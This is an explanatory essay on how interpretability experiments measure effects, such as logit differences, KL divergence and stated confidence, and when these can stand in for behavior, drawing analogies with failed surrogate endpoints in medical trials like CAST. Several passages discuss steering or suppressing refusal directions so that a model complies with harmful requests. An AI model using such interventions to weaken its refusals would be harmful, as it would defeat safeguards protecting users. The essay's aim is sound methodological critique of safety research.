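# Outcome measures for causal tests of language model internals: when logits and confidence can stand in for behavior

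## What an experiment on a model's internals measures

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how the computation inside such a network produces that text. Its main causal tool is the intervention, in which researchers change some of the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) during a run and compare the result with an unmodified run.

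Every comparison of this kind needs an outcome measure, a quantity measured in both runs. Often it is a score for a single next token or the model's stated confidence. But the conclusions tend to be about broader behavior, such as whether the model refuses a dangerous request, deceives its user, or abstains when it doesn't know. Medicine has long used surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcomes patients care about, and some of them have failed badly. How well a token score can stand in for behavior depends partly on how the model turns activations into text.

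### From activations to text

A model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. For each token in the input, it computes a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, researchers call these vectors the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the vector at any layer is the token's starting representation plus the outputs of all the layers so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Attention components carry information between positions, so the vector at the last token can reflect all the text before it.

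That last vector is all the model uses to score the next token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial for non-specialists, go through the arithmetic. Every token $i$ in the vocabulary has its own learned vector $w_i$. Its raw score, the logit, is $z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $h$ is the final vector and $b_i$ a learned constant. Logits can be negative and don't sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

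$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting outside the network; $T = 1$ leaves the logits unchanged. In the tutorial's toy example, a customer-service agent has four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits, so adding 1 to all four logits would not change any probability.

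Decoding uses these probabilities to pick one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so this agent looks up the order every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the agent denies the request in about one run in fifty. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the top token (at $T = 0.5$, the probability of looking up the order rises to 87%), and raising it does the reverse. Many systems also drop the least likely tokens before they sample. The system then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete.

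Generation can amplify small differences because each token becomes input for the next. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that if each sampled token has a 3% chance of being implausible, a 500-token answer almost certainly contains at least one implausible token, and the model conditions every later token on it. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but it maximizes the probability of each next token, not of the whole answer. A score at one position therefore describes one pass of the model, and an answer may take hundreds.

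### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes information by overwriting an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Researchers then check whether the model still does what it did before. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a practical guide by Heimersheim and Nanda, describes using the average as slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

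Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure as three runs. In the clean run, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researchers save the model's activations. In the corrupted run, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the Colosseum prompt but copies in one component's activation from the clean run. If the model favors "Paris" in the patched run but not in the corrupted run, that component carries information the model uses to produce the answer. Copying in this direction tests whether an activation is enough to restore the original answer. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the activation is necessary to keep that answer, and the two tests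 can identify different components.

In steering, researchers add a vector to an activation instead of replacing the activation. They choose a direction $v$ and a coefficient $\alpha$, and change the activation $h$ to $h + \alpha v$ while the model processes text. The direction is often the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another. For refusal, the first set contains prompts the model refuses, and the second contains similar prompts it complies with. Researchers then compare runs with the added direction to runs without it.

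All three fit one formula, which Barez and colleagues give for patching. The effect of an intervention on an input $x$ is

$$s(x) = M(\text{run without the change}) - M(\text{run with the change})$$

where $M$ is the outcome measure. (Many studies subtract the other way round, which only flips the sign.) The intervention and $M$ are separate choices. One and the same steering vector can have a large effect under one $M$ and none under another.

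### What the scores are

The simplest outcome measure $M$ is the probability of one chosen token, such as "Paris". In Zhang and Nanda's setup, the patching effect is this probability in the patched run minus its value in the corrupted run.

Logit difference is the logit of one candidate token minus the logit of another, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". At temperature 1, it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, regardless of the other tokens' logits. Patching studies often rescale the change in logit difference so that 0 means no improvement over the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery of the clean run's value. For steering, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines the effect size as the logit difference with the steering vector minus the logit difference without it.

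KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) takes in the entire vocabulary. For a reference distribution $P$ and another distribution $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they come apart. It measures how much the prediction for the next token changed. It gives no indication of which answer gained.

Stated confidence is different because the model has to write it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measures it by showing a model a question with the model's own earlier answer and asking it to pick one of ten labels, from "No chance" (a probability below 0.1) to "Almost certain" (above 0.9). *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) treats stated confidence as a separate signal from token confidence, the probability the model assigned to the answer when producing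 it, though the two are easy to confuse. In the tests in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above average token confidence on the same items.

Some causal evidence also suggests that the two come from different computations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports interventions at the position just before the answer, where the activations directly produce the logits for the answer's first token. If stated confidence were a readout of those logits, changing the activations there should have shifted it, but it didn't. The representation that did affect stated confidence appeared after the answer. An experiment that changes "confidence" therefore needs to specify whether it means stated confidence or confidence calculated from the logits.

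### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose a model gets a harmful request, and only "Sorry" and "Sure" have any real chance of being the first token of its answer. Let $d$ be the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". At temperature 1, the probability of "Sure" is $1/(1+e^{d})$.

Suppose one intervention lowers $d$ from 4 to 1 on one prompt, and another lowers it from 0.2 to −0.2 on a different prompt.

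| | $d$ from 4 to 1 | $d$ from 0.2 to −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in logit difference | 3 | 0.4 |
| Probability of "Sure" | 2% to 27% | 45% to 55% |
| KL divergence from the original run | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Greedy choice | "Sorry" both times | "Sorry", then "Sure" |

The fall from 4 to 1 is the larger effect by every continuous score in the table, but under greedy decoding it doesn't change how the answer opens, because "Sorry" is still ahead. The fall of 0.4 is less than a seventh as large, yet it changes the opening word every time.

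Under sampling, the order reverses. At $T = 1$, the intervention that had no visible effect under greedy decoding raises the rate of "Sure" from about 2% to 27%, while the other adds only ten points to a rate that was already close to half. At $T = 0.5$, the same fall in the logit gap from 4 to 1 raises the rate from about 0.03% to 12%. The size of an intervention's effect on the model's first word is therefore defined only for a specified decoding method.

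The effect of a logit change on a token's probability depends as much on the starting probability as on the size of the change. Heimersheim and Nanda's guide points out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Both logits and probabilities here describe only the first word of the response, and a model can open with "Sure" and then give a useless answer, or apologize and help anyway.

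### The surrogate and the target

The target behavior is what the researcher ultimately wants to know about, here whether the model's full answer helps with the harmful request. To measure it directly, the researcher generates complete answers with and without the intervention, usually many per prompt, and has a judge label each one as harmful or not. The judge can be a keyword rule written by a person, a trained classifier or another language model. This process is slow, and judges sometimes mislabel answers.

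A logit difference takes a single pass through the network, needs no judge, and registers changes far too small to alter any text. For this reason, *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), a study of whether models' explanations of their answers draw on the real causes, uses two outcome measures and treats neither as a substitute for the other. The first is the next-token distribution at a chosen position, which is sensitive enough to separate a weak effect from its controls. The second is the explanation the model writes, which under greedy decoding changes only if the top-ranked token changes somewhere.

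Many studies use the token score as a surrogate, an outcome measure in place of the target behavior. They infer that because an intervention moved the score, it also moves the behavior. This is plausible because the model produces its answers from token probabilities, but it also requires that when this kind of intervention shifts the score, the behavior shifts in the same direction and by an amount that matters. The numbers for "Sorry" and "Sure" show that this can't be assumed, even for a one-word answer.

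Using logits to measure behavior can be harmless if the target behavior is narrow enough. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) proposes a steering method and evaluates it mainly by having a language model judge open-ended answers. It also includes a multiple-choice test, where the steered model's answer is whichever of the letters A and B has the higher logit. If the question is which letter the model would pick, the sign of the logit difference is the behavior itself. The letter choices become a surrogate when someone uses them to predict how truthfully the model writes in open conversation.

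### Claims about computation and claims about behavior

Much interpretability research never makes this inference, so it would be unfair to hold it to a standard for surrogates. For example, Zhang and Nanda use the sentence "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which a capable model continues with "Mary". Researchers have looked for the attention heads (small components that move information between positions) that make this happen. They want to show that certain heads raise "Mary" over "John" at that position. This claim is about how the model computes its next token, so the logit difference between the two names is a direct measure.

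*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) counts a patch as successful if the sign of the logit difference comes to match the prompt that supplied the activation. It then checks whether the patched run got there through downstream computation that never occurs in natural runs with the same output. If it did, the patch is poor evidence about the model's own mechanism. Reading more generated text wouldn't settle this, because the question is how the model produced the output.

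A behavioral claim is about what the model will do, for example that suppressing a certain direction makes it comply with harmful requests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that an intervention supports a conclusion about the metric the researchers measured, over the prompts they tested. In the paper's refusal example, changing activations at a layer and seeing refusals change supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under those conditions. It doesn't show that this is the model's refusal mechanism, or that the result would hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Similarly, if the metric was an average change in token probability, the experiment supports a claim about token probability, and a claim about refusals requires a further inference. That inference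 may be difficult. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for tracing circuits, the sets of components behind an output, explain the production of one specific token, and that behaviors unfolding over many tokens remain hard to analyze.

The same sentence can express either claim. "This direction controls refusal" might mean that the direction raises the logit of "Sorry" at the start of the answer, or that the model stops refusing when it is removed. One way to tell which is meant is to ask whether the claim would still hold if the researchers had generated the full answers and found them unchanged. The claim about the logit would still hold, but the claim about refusing would not. Supporting the claim about refusing therefore requires either the full answers or a reason to trust the logit as a surrogate for them.

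## How surrogate endpoints failed in medicine

In the 1980s, cardiologists used the suppression of extra heartbeats as a surrogate for preventing death after a heart attack, but two of the drugs that suppressed the beats, encainide and flecainide, killed some of the patients who took them. Many heart attack survivors have these extra beats, which start in the ventricles (the heart's main pumping chambers) before the next normal beat is due. Survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so cardiologists expected drugs that suppressed the beats to prevent deaths. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) puts the number of Americans who received the two drugs at over a quarter of a million a year.

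### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

CDEK's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*, an entry in a database of drug trials, says that epidemiological studies had indicated that complex extra beats added to the risk of sudden death independently of damage to the heart. Doctors could therefore answer the obvious objection that the beats were only a sign of a badly damaged heart, and that the damage was the real cause of death. The pilot study tested four drugs against a placebo in 502 patients, too few to show whether suppressing the beats saved lives.

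The main trial, CAST, began enrolling patients in 1987 to find out. They had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms. All of them first took study drugs openly while doctors looked for one that suppressed the extra beats. According to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a description by the US institute behind the trial, patients could continue only if a drug cut their extra beats by at least 80% and short runs of them by at least 90%. About three quarters of patients met this standard. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, without telling them or their doctors which. Because the surrogate had already improved in every patient compared, a failure to suppress the beats couldn't explain a bad result.

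Summaries of that result often mix two reports. The usual figure of 2.5 times as many deaths comes from the *Preliminary report* (1989), which covered 1,455 patients on encainide, flecainide or placebo. The final count covered 1,498 patients, and the deaths listed by Journal Watch give a slightly lower ratio.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths, preliminary | 56 of 730 | 22 of 725 | 2.5 |
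| Arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests, preliminary | 33 of 730 | 9 of 725 | 3.6 |
| All deaths, final | 63 of 755 | 26 of 743 | 2.4 |

Follow-up averaged ten months. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.5 ran from 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, rose most steeply. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives one-year survival as 95% on placebo and 90% on the drugs, or about one extra death for every 20 patients treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early because of the excess deaths. They continued with a third drug, moricizine, but later stopped that part early for the same reason.

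Nobody had noticed the harm before, and the drug companies' data on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of it (Pratt and Moye, 1990, *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*). This is probably because some heart attack survivors die anyway, and without a placebo group the extra deaths look like deaths from the disease. In the final CAST data, nonfatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were no more common on the drugs, so doctors watching for those would have seen nothing unusual either.

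Even a placebo group won't reveal a drug's harm if researchers look only at the surrogate. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a small trial of another such drug, lorcainide, in which 9 of 48 patients on the drug died within six weeks, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Among the patients with heart recordings at week six, 8% on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 38% on placebo. The paper quotes the trial report's conclusion that lorcainide was an effective antiarrhythmic agent, and its statement that the study wasn't designed to evaluate survival. The conclusion was defensible as a claim about arrhythmias, though only surviving patients could have a recording at week six.

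The CAST investigators didn't know how the drugs killed. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, favor the explanation that flecainide slows electrical signals through heart muscle. In muscle that gets too little blood, this slowing can let a signal circle back and start a dangerous rhythm. They also argue that doctors have applied the result too broadly, since most CAST patients had weakened hearts and many probably still had poor blood flow. The evidence that flecainide is safe in other kinds of heart disease is mostly observational, so the question is unsettled, but it suggests that the same drug and the same surrogate could fail in one population and do better in another.

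According to the National Academies, within a few years cardiology researchers were rarely using surrogates, and large trials that counted patient outcomes had become the norm.

### Four causal diagrams

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) uses causal diagrams to show how a surrogate can fail. In the best case, the disease affects the surrogate, the surrogate affects the outcome, and the treatment changes the outcome only through the surrogate. Each of the four failures breaks this causal chain. In a model experiment, the prompt corresponds to the disease and the intervention to the treatment.

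A surrogate may be off the causal pathway from the disease to the outcome. The disease then causes the surrogate and the outcome separately, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. For example, pregnant women with HIV who have low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies, because the amount of virus in the mother's body affects both her CD4 count and the risk of transmission. Fleming and Powers reason that a drug that raised the CD4 count late in pregnancy would not change the risk to the baby. Similarly, if an internal estimate of uncertainty separately drives a model's stated confidence and its decision to abstain, an intervention that changes only the stated confidence won't change how often the model abstains.

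In a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines, antibody response was at most a partial surrogate for protection. The vaccine that produced the stronger response on two leading antibody measures cut cases by 58% compared with a control that had no whooping cough component, while the other vaccine cut them by 85%. Fleming and Powers think the most likely explanation is that the more effective vaccine contained additional antigens (the components that the immune system learns to recognize), which produced other protective responses. If so, the vaccine with the better antibody results acted on too few of the pathways that mattered. Similarly, a patch can lower the logit of "Sorry" at the start of an answer but leave untouched the computations that make the model break off and refuse three sentences later.

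Surrogates can also miss a benefit if the treatment works by a route that doesn't affect them. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated serious infections because their immune cells kill bacteria poorly. Researchers planning a trial of interferon gamma considered using bacterial killing in the laboratory as the main endpoint, which would have made the trial smaller and shorter, but they counted infections instead. The drug reduced serious infections by 70% and had no detectable effect on bacterial killing, so the laboratory endpoint would have led them to reject a drug that worked. Fleming, Garnett and colleagues (2022), in *Innovations in Pediatric Therapeutics Development*, noted that early measures of tumor response often understate how much immunotherapy extends survival. First-token logits could similarly miss the effect of a steering vector that acts throughout generation,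 if it leaves those logits unchanged but alters what the model writes later.

CAST is an example of a surrogate failing because the treatment has effects independent of the disease process. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, which were the surrogate, but they also caused deaths by a separate route. Similarly, a large coefficient in a steering experiment might lower the logit of "Sorry" as intended but also damage the model's ability to write coherently. The model would then stop refusing without giving usable help.

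These diagrams are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. The Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) records Fleming's view that a complete biological understanding of a complex chronic disease is "almost impossible". Language model researchers have one advantage, which is that they can record every activation in a run, but they still have to work out which changes matter for the behavior.

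### A perfect correlation can still mislead

*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) shows that a surrogate can fail even when it correlates perfectly with the outcome within each group of a trial. In its example trial, each group's patients lie on a straight line relating the surrogate to the outcome, but the treated group's line is steeper than the control group's.

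Suppose high scores are bad on both the surrogate and the outcome. The outcome is always twice the surrogate for patients on placebo and four times the surrogate for treated patients.

| | Surrogate scores | Outcome scores | Average surrogate | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 8, 10, 12 | 16, 20, 24 | 10 | 20 |
| Treatment | 4, 6, 8 | 16, 24, 32 | 6 | 24 |

The correlation within each group is exactly 1. The treatment lowers the average surrogate score by 40%, and the average outcome gets 20% worse. In general, if the lines have slopes $b_C$ (control) and $b_E$ (experimental) and the average surrogate scores are $s_C$ and $s_E$, the outcome gets worse whenever

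$$b_E\, s_E > b_C\, s_C$$

This is a surrogate paradox: the treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate score goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The table hints at the problem, since a surrogate score of 8 corresponds to an outcome of 16 on placebo but 32 on treatment. The Prentice criterion, a formal test for surrogates, rules this out by requiring a given surrogate score to imply the same outcomes in both groups. Researchers could also predict correctly if they knew both lines from earlier trials, but Baker and Kramer consider that rare in practice.

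Different slopes are plausible. Baker and Kramer give the example of adenomas, bowel growths, some of which can become cancerous while others are harmless. Suppose 20% of people on placebo have an adenoma, a quarter of these adenomas are dangerous, and a fifth of the dangerous ones become cancer. The cancer rate is then 1%. A drug that removes only harmless adenomas could lower the adenoma rate to 12% without preventing any cancers. If it also made dangerous adenomas slightly more common, so that they were half of the remaining 12%, the cancer rate would rise to 1.2%. Something similar appeared in a trial of finasteride, where treated men had fewer prostate cancers but a larger share of those cancers were high-grade. The trial illustrates how the slopes could differ, but it doesn't prove that finasteride increased deaths from prostate cancer.

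For a language model, the equivalent would be a logit difference that perfectly predicts refusal rates across prompts within unmodified runs and within steered runs, but the same logit difference corresponds to a higher refusal rate in one set of runs than in the other. So a high correlation across prompts doesn't show that steering the logit difference will change refusals in the expected direction.

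A kidney disease trial came close to Baker and Kramer's picture. It compared two doses of a drug that raises hematocrit, the proportion of red cells in the blood. In both groups, patients with higher hematocrit died less often, with a risk about 30% lower for every ten points. Fleming (2016), in *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gives hematocrits of 30% on the standard dose and 42% on the high dose, so one would have expected the high dose to save many lives. But 202 of 618 patients on the high dose died or had a heart attack, against 164 of 615 on the standard dose. Fleming puts the relative risk at 1.30, with a confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.79. The trial is therefore weaker evidence of harm than CAST, but it clearly didn't show the large benefit expected from the correlation.

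### Denser bones and lower blood sugar

A treatment can have a large effect on a surrogate without helping patients. In *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, DeMets describes a trial of sodium fluoride in 202 postmenopausal women, all of whom also took calcium. Fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the spine and 12% in the neck of the thighbone. But the added bone evidently didn't make their skeletons stronger, since the women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 on placebo.

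The diabetes drug rosiglitazone is a less clear-cut case. Regulators approved it in the US in 1999 and in Europe in 2000 because it lowered blood sugar in short trials. According to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, a later trial followed 4,447 patients for six years and found more hospital admissions for heart failure and no improvement in cardiovascular risk. Blood sugar was therefore not a reasonable surrogate for heart disease, but Fleming and Powers count long-term blood sugar as a validated surrogate for the damage that diabetes does to small blood vessels.

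Exaggeration may be more common than failures like these. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* also reports that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overestimate the benefits of treatment by more than 40%. The lower end of the confidence interval is 5%, so the typical exaggeration could be much smaller. An experiment on a model could likewise get the direction of a behavioral effect right but overstate its size.

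### Why blood pressure earned its place

High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, and patients feel no immediate benefit from lowering it. Even so, *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) described blood pressure as a well-accepted surrogate. Makers of new blood pressure drugs had to show only that the drugs lowered blood pressure, not that they prevented heart attacks or strokes, because earlier trials had amply shown that lowering blood pressure reduces both.

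In 2005, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed a much larger body of evidence. Fleming and Powers describe analyses that covered about 500,000 patients. For each trial, researchers plotted the drug's effect on blood pressure against its effect on cardiovascular events, such as strokes and heart attacks. The effect on blood pressure reliably predicted the effect on cardiovascular events. Because each point on the plot compares randomly assigned groups, the evidence shows what happens when a treatment lowers blood pressure, not just that people with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes. A surrogate endpoint needs this kind of evidence because it is used to predict a treatment's effect.

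The researchers also checked each class of drug separately, including diuretics, beta-blockers and calcium channel blockers, since each might have its own side effects. Cholesterol shows that a surrogate can work for one class of drug and fail for another. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent deaths. Hormone therapy with estrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but Baker and Kramer note that it increased cardiac events in a randomized trial. Torcetrapib, a drug from another class, improved cholesterol further when patients took it with a statin. The investigators stopped its main trial early because more patients taking it were dying, possibly from the rise in blood pressure it caused.

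Treatments' effects on blood pressure predicted their effects on stroke very well, on heart attacks and overall mortality less well, and on heart failure poorly. To get comparable evidence for a logit difference, researchers would need to measure both it and the model's full answers across many interventions. They would need to check steering vectors and ablations separately, because the two can have different side effects. They would also need to check each target behavior separately, since a score that predicts whether a model refuses may not reliably predict whether its answers are harmful.

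## Does the surrogate carry the whole effect?

The evidence for blood pressure came from many trials, which researchers with a new surrogate usually don't have. Statisticians have therefore also proposed criteria for a single experiment that measures both the surrogate and the target. Most of these criteria amount to checking whether the intervention affects the target only through the surrogate.

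Let $Z$ be 1 for runs with the intervention and 0 for runs without it. Let $S$ be the surrogate, such as a refusal score defined as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the start of the answer. Let $T$ be the target, such as whether the full answer is safe.

### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined $S$ as a surrogate for an outcome $T$ if a test of the null hypothesis that a treatment has no effect on $S$ is also a valid test of the null hypothesis that it has no effect on $T$. The definition doesn't require the two effects to be of similar size.

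Prentice then gave conditions that researchers can check against data. The main one, now known as the Prentice criterion, is

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

Once researchers know $S$, knowing $Z$ does not help them predict $T$ any better. $S$ must also help predict $T$, and the changes in $S$ must not have consequences for $T$ that cancel out exactly.

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, spelled out why the criterion works when $T$ is a yes-or-no outcome. For a surrogate with separate values $s$, the rate of the outcome in each group is

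$$P(T=1 \mid Z) = \sum_s P(T=1 \mid S=s, Z)\, P(S=s \mid Z)$$

Under the criterion, $Z$ drops out of the first factor, so any difference in $T$ between the groups must come from the second factor, the distribution of $S$. If the intervention does not change that distribution, the rate of $T$ does not change either.

For the refusal score, this means that steered and unsteered answers that start with the same score, such as 3, must be safe equally often.

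Prentice's discussion of breast cancer screening shows how demanding this is. Colleagues wanted to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. Among women without such a diagnosis, screening could not change the death rate, so "advanced" had to be broad enough to include nearly every cancer that kills. The same had to hold among women with the diagnosis, so "advanced" also had to be narrow enough that screening no longer made any difference. It's hard to satisfy both requirements. Similarly, if the surrogate is whether an answer opens with a refusal, steering must not change the share of harmful answers among those that open with a refusal, or among those that don't.

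A surrogate also meets the criterion only for particular interventions, so a refusal score that meets it for one steering vector may fail it for another. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea of surrogates, and cited a trial in which large differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol did not bring the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

### Why a passed test proves little

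The usual test is to estimate the effect of $Z$ on $T$, add $S$ to the statistical model, and see whether the effect of $Z$ disappears. Wang, Sandrock and colleagues (2011), in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, did this for natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis. Their surrogate was the number of relapses in the first year, and their target was lasting worsening of disability over two years. Among 856 patients, the drug cut the rate of worsening by 39% ($P = 0.001$). After adjustment for relapses, the reduction was 9% and no longer statistically significant ($P = 0.55$). Wang and colleagues concluded that relapses passed this test.

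This conclusion is stronger than the test can support. A non-significant result could mean that no effect remains or that a modest one does. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, note that such tests can rule out a poor surrogate but never confirm a good one, because that would require proving a null hypothesis. Wang and colleagues themselves mention another drug, glatiramer acetate, that reduced relapses but was not shown to slow the worsening of disability over two years.

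Violations can also cause large errors without being detected. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) examines online experiments, where companies use quick signals such as website visits to predict slow outcomes such as purchases. These predictions rely on a version of Prentice's criterion. In data on 64,000 customers, the predicted effect was off by 25%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A diagnostic test detected the violation in just 11% of random splits of the data. It did detect the violation in a dataset of 14 million users. But larger samples don't remove the problem, because they also narrow the confidence intervals, so smaller violations are enough to make the intervals miss the true effect.

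A more basic limitation is that testing the criterion requires measuring $T$, which already shows what the intervention did to the behavior. The surrogate saves work only in a later study that measures $S$ alone. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) covers this situation, and its method needs assumptions about how far the relationship between $S$ and $T$ carries over from the first study to the second.

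### The proportion explained

Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for, instead of testing whether it accounts for all of it. Let $\beta$ be the effect of $Z$ on $T$, and $\beta_S$ the effect that remains after adjustment for $S$. The proportion explained is

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

If adjustment removes the effect completely, $PE$ is 1. If adjustment makes no difference, $PE$ is 0.

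They tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men. The surrogate was cholesterol after one year, and the target was a heart attack or death from coronary heart disease. On the log-odds scale, the drug's effect was −0.26 before adjusting for cholesterol and −0.13 after, so cholesterol explained about half of it. But the 95% confidence interval for that proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91. That was enough to conclude that cholesterol explained some of the effect, but they judged the interval too wide to show how much.

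The estimate is so imprecise because it divides one uncertain number by another. Freedman and colleagues calculated how often researchers could show that a surrogate explained a given share of the effect on $T$, assuming that it truly explained the whole effect and that other conditions resembled those of the cholesterol trial. With an effect of two standard errors, roughly the threshold for statistical significance, researchers would have a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explained at least half of it. With four standard errors, the chance rises to 92%. The chance of showing that it explained at least three quarters is only 73% even with eight standard errors. Few disease prevention trials find effects that large. Experiments on models may do so more often, since researchers can easily add a thousand prompts.

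The share of an effect that a surrogate explains depends on the scale, and more data won't fix this. Suppose the log of the odds ratio falls from 2 to 1 after adjustment for the surrogate. The surrogate then explains 50% of the effect on the log scale, but 73% if the effect is measured as the odds ratio minus 1, which is also a reasonable scale. Researchers who switch between logits and probabilities will face the same ambiguity.

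### A steering vector that backfires

Suppose 50% of a model's answers to a set of harmful requests are safe, and a steering vector raises the refusal score by 2 units on every prompt. Among both unsteered and steered answers, the share of safe answers is 10 percentage points higher for each extra unit of score. But steering also turns some answers into garbled half-refusals that still give away the dangerous content, which lowers the share of safe answers by 30 percentage points at any given score.

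Someone who looked only at the score would predict that the share of safe answers rises by 2 × 10 = 20 points, to 70%. The actual share is 50 + 20 − 30 = 40%. The score improves but the answers get less safe, which is the surrogate paradox, as in CAST.

The effect of steering on safety is −10 points before adjustment for the score and −30 after it. The proportion explained is therefore

$$PE = 1 - \frac{-30}{-10} = -2$$

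A true proportion can't be −2. If the score still accounts for a gain of 20 points but the direct path has a different effect, the ratio can take almost any value:

| Effect of the direct path | Net effect on safe answers | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| +20 points | +40 points | 0.5 |
| 0 | +20 points | 1 |
| −10 points | +10 points | 2 |
| −19 points | +1 point | 20 |
| −20 points | 0 | undefined |
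| −30 points | −10 points | −2 |

The ratio behaves like a proportion only when the two effects have the same sign. When they have opposite signs, the net effect in the denominator can be close to zero, which makes the ratio very large. Even a ratio of 1 doesn't establish that the surrogate carries the whole effect, because two direct paths might cancel. For example, steering could lose 15 points by garbling some answers and gain 15 by making others too vague to use. Reporting the two effects separately, here +20 and −30 points, is more informative.

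### Where the paradox comes from

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists three situations that can produce the paradox. The damaged text illustrates one of them, in which a direct path works against the path through the surrogate.

Confounding, where some other factor influences both $S$ and $T$, can also make a surrogate misleading. Randomizing the intervention doesn't prevent this, because the surrogate itself isn't randomized. In the steering example, the confounder could be how blatantly harmful each request is. Suppose each extra unit of blatancy raises the refusal score by 1 and separately raises the share of safe answers by 15 points. Each unit of the score itself lowers that share by 5 points, perhaps because a model that has apologized is more likely to offer a risky compromise. Across unsteered prompts,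 each extra unit of score then goes with a 15 − 5 = 10 point increase in the share of safe answers. Steering adds 2 units to the score and doesn't otherwise affect the answers, yet the share of safe answers falls by 2 × 5 = 10 points.

These figures match those in the damaged-text example, and they still match after adjustment. A steered answer comes from a request 2 units less blatant than that of an unsteered answer with the same score, so it is 30 points less safe. The proportion explained is again −2. An analyst who has only $Z$, $S$ and $T$ therefore can't tell whether steering damaged the text or the score was misleading all along.

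Chen gives a simpler case, with a hidden cause $U$, in which $S = Z + U$ and $T = S + U$. The whole effect of $Z$ passes through $S$, but the Prentice criterion fails because at any given $S$ the treated cases have a lower $U$. The proportion explained is 2. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns of the opposite error, in which data can satisfy the criterion without supporting a causal claim. It cites Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causality, for the point that adjusting for a surrogate in a statistical model is not equivalent to controlling it in an experiment.

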